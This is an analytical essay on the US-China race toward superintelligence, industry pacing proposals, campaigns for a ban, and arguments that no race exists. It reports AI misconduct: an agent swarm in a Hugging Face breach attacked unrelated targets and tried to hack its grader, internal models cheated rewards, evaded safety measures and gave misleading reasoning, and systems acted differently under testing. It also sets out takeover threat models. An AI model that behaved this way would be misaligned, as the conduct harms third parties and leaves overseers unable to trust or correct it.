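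Amodei gave two reasons for his own call on September 12. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

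His plan has three parts:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

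Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He did not promise to train more slowly, and said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Altman replied the same day in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", called the access for evaluators a great idea and wrote that OpenAI would do the same. He also told employees that the company was considering slowing development. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment on behalf of xAI. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin counts Google's leaders among those who agreed within 24 hours. The concrete result was that two companies promised access to outside evaluators, though neither specified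 a pace of development.

### Answers from Beijing and from outside the industry

Trump refused, partly because he wants to stay ahead of China, a goal Amodei shares. Beijing refused as well. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", and Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" served no one's interests. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing also compared the calls to a Cold War playbook. Guo had an obvious interest in saying so, but China has a real reason to be suspicious of the careful-leader argument, because it would have to accept second place under a plan in which everyone slows down and the United States stays in front.

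Outside analysts mostly doubted that the companies could do what they said. Martin, who used to help screen foreign investment at the US Treasury, described a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would slow down without some assurance that the other would too. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the September statements. John Strand, who runs a security company, told TechRadar that restrictions adopted by one company or one country would not hold until the United States, China and the main laboratories negotiated together.

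Dave Karpf, a scholar of politics and the internet, attacked the idea that the industry should set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them.

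That is a good objection, though Amodei does want governments to make the access compulsory. The harder problem is who goes first, since the state legislators told the companies to agree among themselves, while the companies say some kinds of agreement are legally risky without government support. Altman had already said that any slowdown must not look like "collusion among the frontier labs", according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*.

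### What employees feared in November

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources told her that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

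Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and the sources said more capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating, sometimes by going around safety measures. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but the sources said the most advanced internal models now show less of it, and some produce a misleading cover story instead. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

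OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Mills gives no figure for "many", and anonymous sources who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues. Even so, the account matters greatly to the careful-leader argument because it concerns the companies that make that argument most seriously. If they keep their best models private but use them to build better ones, their lead will grow while the public learns less about the danger. Anthropic at least acknowledges this in its statement.

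### If every company says that somebody else will build it

For any one company, the claim that somebody else will build powerful AI if it doesn't is very likely true. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers would still be training models. But the claim is a forecast about a small number of companies, and those companies help make it come true. Suppose five of them lead the field and each would stop if the other four did. Each can honestly say that the others will carry on, but all five would stop under an agreement they trusted.

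So the claim is a decent reason not to quit the race alone, but it doesn't justify avoiding an agreement. It also gets weaker each time another leader says he would rather slow down. By September at least three rival chief executives had said so in public, which makes it hard for any of them to treat the others' recklessness as a given.

The argument also depends on who would otherwise build it first. Congress could restrain a careless American company by law, but if the rival is Chinese, Americans would need an agreement with Beijing or export controls effective enough to let them slow down without falling behind. Amodei uses both versions of the argument, asking for rules at home and citing the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason not to stop altogether.

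The preference for a careful leader has a similar weakness. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, which had promised to develop AI for the benefit of everyone, and added one more competitor at the frontier. Amodei believes Anthropic has done more to improve its rivals' practices than to hurry them, and he may be right. But his evidence is mostly his own experience with recruits and customers, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without his company.

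### How much of a lead companies have spent on safety

The companies have given up some of their lead for safety. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach and delayed Astra, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay its share sale. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale, but Amodei writes that it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports two further steps that he announced on November 30. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit'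 on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time.

These are real sacrifices, but small ones by Amodei's own measure. He had talked of giving up six months of a two-year lead, and six weeks is about a quarter of those six months. He also wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*), and the voluntary one is less than a quarter as long.

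The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that, having read the new offer, he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, within the extra year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because people and older models could continue the research during the waits.

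The companies reply that no single firm can stop alone, and they are probably right. A company that left the frontier would lose its influence over the others, and its customers would move to a rival. But this is a much weaker argument against slowing down by a few months. Anthropic delayed training by six weeks and remained one of the leaders, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price proves little, but the rise was not the punishment that Martin expected. Nobody knows how much longer a company could wait before the delay did it serious harm. If Zuckerberg is right that rivals copy innovations within months, no American company is two years ahead of the others, and longer delays would need an agreement or a law.

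Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he does not regard "someone will build it" as a sufficient reason on its own. For now, Anthropic itself decides whether that condition has been met. OpenAI has made a comparable promise to pause development until it has better controls if a model reaches the highest risk level in its safety policy. After the Hugging Face breach, several outside experts thought OpenAI's models might have reached that level. When Nolan reported this a week later, OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had.

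## The case for stopping the race to protect human survival

People who want to stop the race do not trust AI companies to decide when the race has become too dangerous. They want governments to keep anyone from building superintelligence, or at least to slow everyone down. Many of them agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence may come soon and would be extraordinarily powerful. They conclude that trying to build it first would be a mistake even for the country most likely to succeed.

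### Three risks of a race

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued for stopping the race, mainly to an American audience. They think a race exposes a country to three risks: a rival could overtake it, the contest could start a war, and humanity could lose control of AI.

The simplest risk of racing is being overtaken, since at most one country can win and it may not be the United States. An American crash programme might also provoke a Chinese one, though whether China already has one is disputed.

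War could start in several ways. AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, which tempts governments to automate them, perhaps even decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rival governments could not measure each other's AI capability, so both might believe they would win a war. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might also attack first. Rendall and colleagues have some doubts about this last possibility, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan, where a war between China and the United States is already possible, also produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

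The new risk is that people lose control of an AI system. Developers can see what a system does in training but mostly cannot see why, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour. Frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could be dangerous without any hostility to people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so it would have reasons to gather power and resist correction. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

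If a country reaches superintelligence first and cannot control it, its own citizens are in as much danger as everyone else. In an ordinary arms race, the winner can at least expect to be safer than the loser.

Aschenbrenner proposed using part of the American lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm it. The US government would also have to care about safety then, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. A different president might resolve the concern about Trump, but the danger of an attack is harder to remove, because a bigger American lead gives China more reason to act before it is too late.

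### Is the risk proven?

Yudkowsky and Soares put the danger much higher. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their bestseller from September 2025, calls for an immediate halt to the development of superhuman AI. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs. They argue that losing control is the default outcome, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). A modern AI system's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and researchers mostly cannot tell what each one does. A system that behaved well in training may therefore have goals nobody chose. The book also tells a detailed story of how a disaster might happen, though a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that the story is only an example.

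A review in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, called the book's central thesis unproven. It listed three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they showed that current training does not reliably keep capable systems within their limits. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so the episode is little evidence of whether a misaligned system could defeat everyone. It was a clear warning, though, and the response so far has been some promises from companies and a refusal from the White House, which is discouraging for anyone who expects a serious accident to stop the race by itself.

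Expert opinion does not settle the matter. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues use, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. The researcher Rose Hadshar, whom they also cite, reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk was large or that there was none. But the case for stopping does not depend on Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. Most people would refuse to board a plane if engineers estimated that it had a one-in-ten chance of crashing, even without proof that it would crash.

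### What racing does to safety work

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a bad choice even for a country that cares only about itself. They identify five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- Misaligned AI takes over.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
- One state attacks another to stop it from getting AGI.
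- Many smaller disruptions weaken societies until they collapse.
- People hand over power gradually to AI systems that each do what their users ask.

Better alignment would directly solve only the first of these problems. The others also need laws, international agreements and institutions that can cope with rapid change. A race leaves less time for politics, which is slow, and encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate.

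Supporters of speed reply that delay would make sick people wait longer for cures, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that, all else being equal, it is better to have benefits sooner. Like Amodei, supporters also say that researchers need powerful models to learn how to align them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They will therefore have learned less by the time any given level of capability arrives.

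They also borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe only while the most capable system stays within the range its developers know how to handle. Safety tests can show a developer that it is about to leave that range, but a race makes these tests much less useful because the developer is under pressure not to stop.

This is a strong argument for slowing down, but it does not support stopping forever, since one of its premises is that researchers learn from better models. Kreps raised another objection to delay, that rivals could misjudge each other during a long wait for AGI. Her objection applies better to a slow, secretive race than to an agreed halt that each side can check.

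### When holding back makes sense

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries in which only the order of the payoffs matters. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and change them as their argument proceeds.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
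| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The bottom row is the trust dilemma that *The Manhattan Trap* describes, in which each country should hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

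Some advocates of stopping the race argue that racing alone is less valuable because the winner's lead may be too small to dominate anyone. Dominance might require a lead of many generations of AI, and rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres. These advocates rate AI companies' protection against hackers at about two or three on a five-level scale, too low to keep out a determined state.

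Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy by the third row, but this is true only of strict dominance. With those numbers, a country never does worse by racing, and it does better if its rival races. Their conclusion so depends on the last step, which assumes that cooperation brings large gains of its own. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

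Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, find the point at which one game turns into the other. Let *A* be the value of getting AGI first and *B* the value of getting it second. Let *x* be the chance that a careful country still beats a hasty one, and *c* the cost that both countries bear if either is hasty. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does when

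(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 16. If the harm from the shared danger is greater than 16, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual racing is stable too, so the countries need a way to coordinate on restraint. Abraham and colleagues count the full harm as soon as one country is hasty, so a country whose rival is already racing adds no danger by joining in. Critics of racing would dispute that assumption because they think a second racer makes the first more reckless.

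### An expected-value example

A worked example with invented numbers can show how much depends on a few judgements. Suppose a government values winning with AI under control at 100, mutual restraint at 60, a rival's victory at −200 and loss of control at −1,000.

If the government races, its rival races too. There is a 20% chance that somebody loses control. If nobody does, the government wins 70% of the time. The expected value of racing is

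0.2 × (−1,000) + 0.8 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200)) = −192.

If the government holds back, there is a 40% chance that its rival does the same. Otherwise the rival builds superintelligence alone. Suppose this halves the chance of losing control to 10%, because nobody is chasing the rival. That outcome is worth 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × (−200) = −280, so the expected value of holding back is

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (−280) = −144.

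Both choices look bad, but holding back is better. The table changes one judgement at a time and keeps the chance that the rival also holds back at 40%. The last column shows how high that chance would have to be for holding back to be better.

| Case | Loss of control in a race | Value of rival's victory | Racing | Holding back | Chance of a match needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | −200 | −192 | −144 | 26% |
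| AI is easier to control | 5% | −200 | −41 | −108 | 64% |
| AI is harder to control | 50% | −200 | −495 | −216 | None |
| Rival's victory is tolerable | 20% | −50 | −156 | −63 | None |
| Rival's victory is as bad as losing control | 20% | −1,000 | −384 | −576 | 58% |

A government that thinks it is unlikely to lose control of AI should race unless it is fairly confident that its rival will hold back. If it puts the chance of losing control at 50%, it should hold back even if its rival does not. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance higher.

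The bottom row resembles the Cold War slogan "better dead than red". Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's warning that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. People can also disagree about the scale. Anyone who counts all future generations will rate extinction far worse than −1,000, and those who expect a rival's dictatorship to last forever may do the same for defeat.

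The example also assumes that a lone developer is more careful than one in a race. If the rival were as likely to lose control working alone as in a race, racing and holding back would tie at −192 in the starting case. An agreement that each side could check would also raise the 40% chance of a match, so even a government that prefers to race today has a reason to find out whether such an agreement is possible.

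### Three different demands

Campaigners for stopping AI want different things, though they often speak as if they agreed. Some want a permanent ban on superintelligence, others want a ban until somebody shows that it is safe, and others want development to continue more slowly.

The best-known demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". It has more than 71,000 signatures. A group of scientists and public figures called for a halt on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

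*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists some of the first signers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Mike Mullen, the top US military officer under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, both signed. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed. The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

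The breadth of the list makes it hard to dismiss the demand as the project of one party or profession, but it also obscures a disagreement about whether superintelligence should ever be built. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Russell denied that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry, however, called superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called it completely unnecessary. If researchers solved alignment, Bengio might support going ahead, but Fry's objection would still apply.

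The conditions are also vague. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or which public has to approve. Tegmark answers that experts can settle the wording once there is political will for a law.

A US poll that the institute released with the statement provides some evidence of that will. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark took this last figure to mean that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes beyond the poll, because someone who is unsure or wants more regulation may still want the United States to win the race.

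Some proposals would slow the race rather than stop it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep moving towards superintelligence, but slowly, and would be open about everything except the trained models. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked only for the means to slow down. When world leaders called for pacing at the United Nations that September, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

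What to demand depends on the kind of danger. If safety research needs only more time, a slower pace may be enough and would give up the fewest benefits. If nobody can control a superintelligence at all, a slower pace only postpones the disaster. A conditional ban suits people who do not know which is true, though somebody still has to decide when the conditions are met.

### The campaign for prohibition

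Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wants a global ban on superintelligent AI. On September 23, 2026, eleven days after Amodei asked for a slowdown, Miotti urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

A year earlier, Miotti (2025) had argued in *The AI Ban We Need* that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more competent than people, although many experts expected superintelligence within five years. The essay appeared with satellite images of the ozone hole, as an example of a global threat that countries had stopped by acting together quickly. The comparison is encouraging but weak, because manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and no government expected refrigerants to let it dominate its rivals.

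Other campaigners have framed the demand as a matter of national security. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, urged Britain to treat the development of superintelligence as an unprecedented security threat. It argued that sovereignty over AI must include humanity's control of it, so prohibition would serve Britain's own security.

### Enforcement and the least careful developer

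A ban on superintelligence would require governments to monitor what people do with computers. An essay in Persuasion, an online magazine, argues that this is possible for now because building frontier AI is an industrial process too large to hide easily. The essay calls for the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and work for an international agreement. But it warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years, and might eventually put superintelligence within reach of terrorists.

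The essay treats this as a reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that restrictions can last, because they expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. If they are right, enforcing a ban might at first require inspecting only large data centres but later require surveillance of ordinary computers. That is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but it matters less for a temporary one, as long as researchers learn how to control superintelligence before small groups can build it.

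Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, raised a different objection to the 2025 statement. Somebody would have to do the research showing that superintelligence was safe, and he expected that job to go to a global body controlled by governments, which already have armies and police. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". His objection is a serious one to a ban that governments intend to lift, but it doesn't apply to a permanent ban.

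When any one of many actors can take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse". In AI, the least cautious actor could be a developer who ignores the rules. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The immediate problem is smaller than this number implies, because very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model today. But a voluntary pause by careful companies would still not be enough, which is why campaigners want binding rules for all developers.

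Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share any method they find for aligning AI, which could help even if a ban fails. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a country that learns how to align AI has good reason to share the method. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would help even countries that had refused to sign a treaty, but a developer who knew the safe method could still skip it to save time.

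## The case that there is no race to win

Most people who want to win the race to superintelligence, and most who want to stop it, agree that the race exists. A smaller group thinks both sides are wrong. Some argue that China is not trying to reach superintelligence first. Others say that no country could stay ahead long enough to matter, or that companies, governments and power grids will determine how fast AI changes the world. These arguments do not depend on one another.

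None of these sceptics denies that American and Chinese companies compete. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* distinguishes a race for total domination from ordinary competition over technology, and notes that for years people who spoke of an AI race did not necessarily mean a race for world domination. The sceptics doubt that there is a race for domination, and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on one.

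### The companies that told the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (May 2025). In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that almost all the people promoting the strong form of the race narrative are Westerners. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

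In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed it with *When the Chips Are Down*, which traces who used the story and what they wanted from it. One of the four presented much of the material in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on newspaper advertisements, industry papers, testimony to Congress, lobbying documents, political donations and interviews with China specialists.

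It dates the American fear of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee about Chinese military spending on AI in a period when his company won a $249 million defence deal. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan, to support requests including faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules.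 Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, called it an open secret in Washington that if you "attach the word China to anything", you can get it done.

Besides companies, state actors and policy pundits have promoted the idea of an AI race. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of the academic and policy literature, found that the main driver of the narrative was these groups' securitisation of AI, which they see as key to national security and ideological competition. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes how a general worry in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China in particular.

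Some of the people who made that turn feared catastrophe from AI and had no commercial interest in it. They helped create the belief in a race that they would now like to slow down. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, was one of the officials behind the Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022. Research groups funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks, also shaped the administration's thinking. (The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

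This is good evidence that the story was useful, but weaker evidence that it is false, because an arms manufacturer who warns of an invasion may be right. The advertisements and testimony also can't show how many officials changed their minds because of them. One has to look at China to settle whether the race is real.

### What China appears to want

Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, that the country's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that nobody had seen signs of investment in it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They also pointed to growing official interest in safety, including a proposed oversight system and a new Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

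Later documents mostly fit their account. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national plan for AI, aims to spread applications through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 does say China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A serious government attempt at AGI would require pooling the country's computing power, which the state has not done.

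The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want AGI. But Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry, plenty of specialised data and few advanced chips. Her explanation is convincing, but it should make sceptics a little uneasy, because China may lack the means to race rather than the desire, and it might behave differently if it had more chips.

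Qiushi's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), roughly "As AI gets stronger, what do we need more?", offers some evidence of how Communist Party writers think. Qiushi, the party's theory journal, published this set of essays on its website in June 2026. One contributor, Yang Jianlei, calls AI a "production tool" in the Marxist sense, which extends human abilities and has no mind of its own. He thinks panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. But he also calls dependence on foreign training chips a bottleneck, and wants China to move from following other countries to leading them.

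Other Chinese writers use openly competitive language. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), a survey of AI's development and governance, describes the major countries as pouring resources into a fierce contest for the high ground of future development. Amadori and colleagues had already noted two signs of state interest: a trillion-yuan investment in AI and robotics, and reports that Chinese AI leaders had been warned not to travel to the United States, where officials might press them for secrets or detain them. A government would do both in a race to superintelligence, but also to protect an important industry.

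On November 16, 2026, Qing Yuan (2026) warned in Qiushi that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. According to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

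Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for treating too much of AI as a security matter and repeatedly imposing export controls. A follow-up in Qiushi, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), on building a fair system of global governance, calls for firm red lines and AI that always stays under human control, but also for reasonable room for industry to experiment. It suggests that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Neither text calls for anyone to slow down. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the planning agency had announced on November 3 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

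The party's own theorists now discuss superintelligence as a danger, which is hard to square with Aschenbrenner's picture of a government bent on getting it first. However, an essay in a party journal is not a policy, and Beijing gains from looking like the responsible power. The essay also weakens one part of the sceptics' case, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke relied partly on Beijing's doubts that AGI was near. If the leadership takes an intelligence explosion seriously, it has more reason both to want limits and to fear coming second.

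Chinese developers are also pursuing more powerful AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

Public evidence suggests that China wants to lead the AI industry and stop depending on American chips, and that it has no crash programme for superintelligence. Outsiders cannot rule out a secret one, but it would need chips, electricity and researchers on a scale that is difficult to hide, and China is short of chips.

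### Chip sales and American intentions

American behaviour also raises doubts about the race. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build it. Yet Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out that in 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI plan and decided to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. It later allowed sales of the highly capable H200 under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to race.

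David Sacks, then the administration's AI adviser, defended the chip sales by arguing that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to build its own, and that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Given those beliefs, selling chips is a way to win, but it makes no sense in the race that Aschenbrenner describes.

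Bargaining and lobbying also influenced the decisions to allow chip sales. NUS's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang became a US-China middleman and changed everything* credits Huang with helping to persuade the administration to allow the H20, and suggests that China's limits on exports of rare earths, which chipmakers need, made him more persuasive. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) finds evidence of American leverage in the conditions attached to the H200. A government that believes in a race can still make concessions when its opponent controls something it needs, so the sales do not prove what officials think. But they make it unlikely that fear of Chinese superintelligence overrides all of this administration's other concerns. That fear came closer to doing so under President Biden, whose senior officials told Axios that every move was meant to keep China from winning.

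The chips matter to Chinese AI developers, whatever the seller intends. In a debate at Johns Hopkins University reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. She added that Chinese developers need twice the power to get the same results. If so, Washington's decisions about market share also affect how closely China can follow the US in AI research.

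### How long a lead lasts

Zhang (2026) writes that for years the prevailing assumption in Washington was that the American lead would be large and durable. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, disputes that assumption and two others. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing and asks whether dropping safety rules would help one of them win. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would. In 2025, for instance, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House passed the ban, but it never became law.

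Abiri finds three assumptions behind the belief:

- Extra speed buys a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow companies down a great deal.
- Going faster without safeguards makes a country more secure.

He argues that a lead would not last, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. This is some evidence, but test scores can hide a real difference. Suppose one model answers 91% of the questions on a test and another 82%, and a year later their successors score 99% and 97%. The gap has fallen from nine points to two, but the weaker model has gone from making twice as many mistakes as the stronger one to making three times as many.

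Abiri's evidence on how rules affect competitiveness comes largely from research on environmental law, including a review that found generally small effects. AI may be different. A factory can spend a year fitting filters without losing its market, but Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days could use up most of a lead that lasts only a few months. However, a lead that short is also less worth protecting than a longer one.

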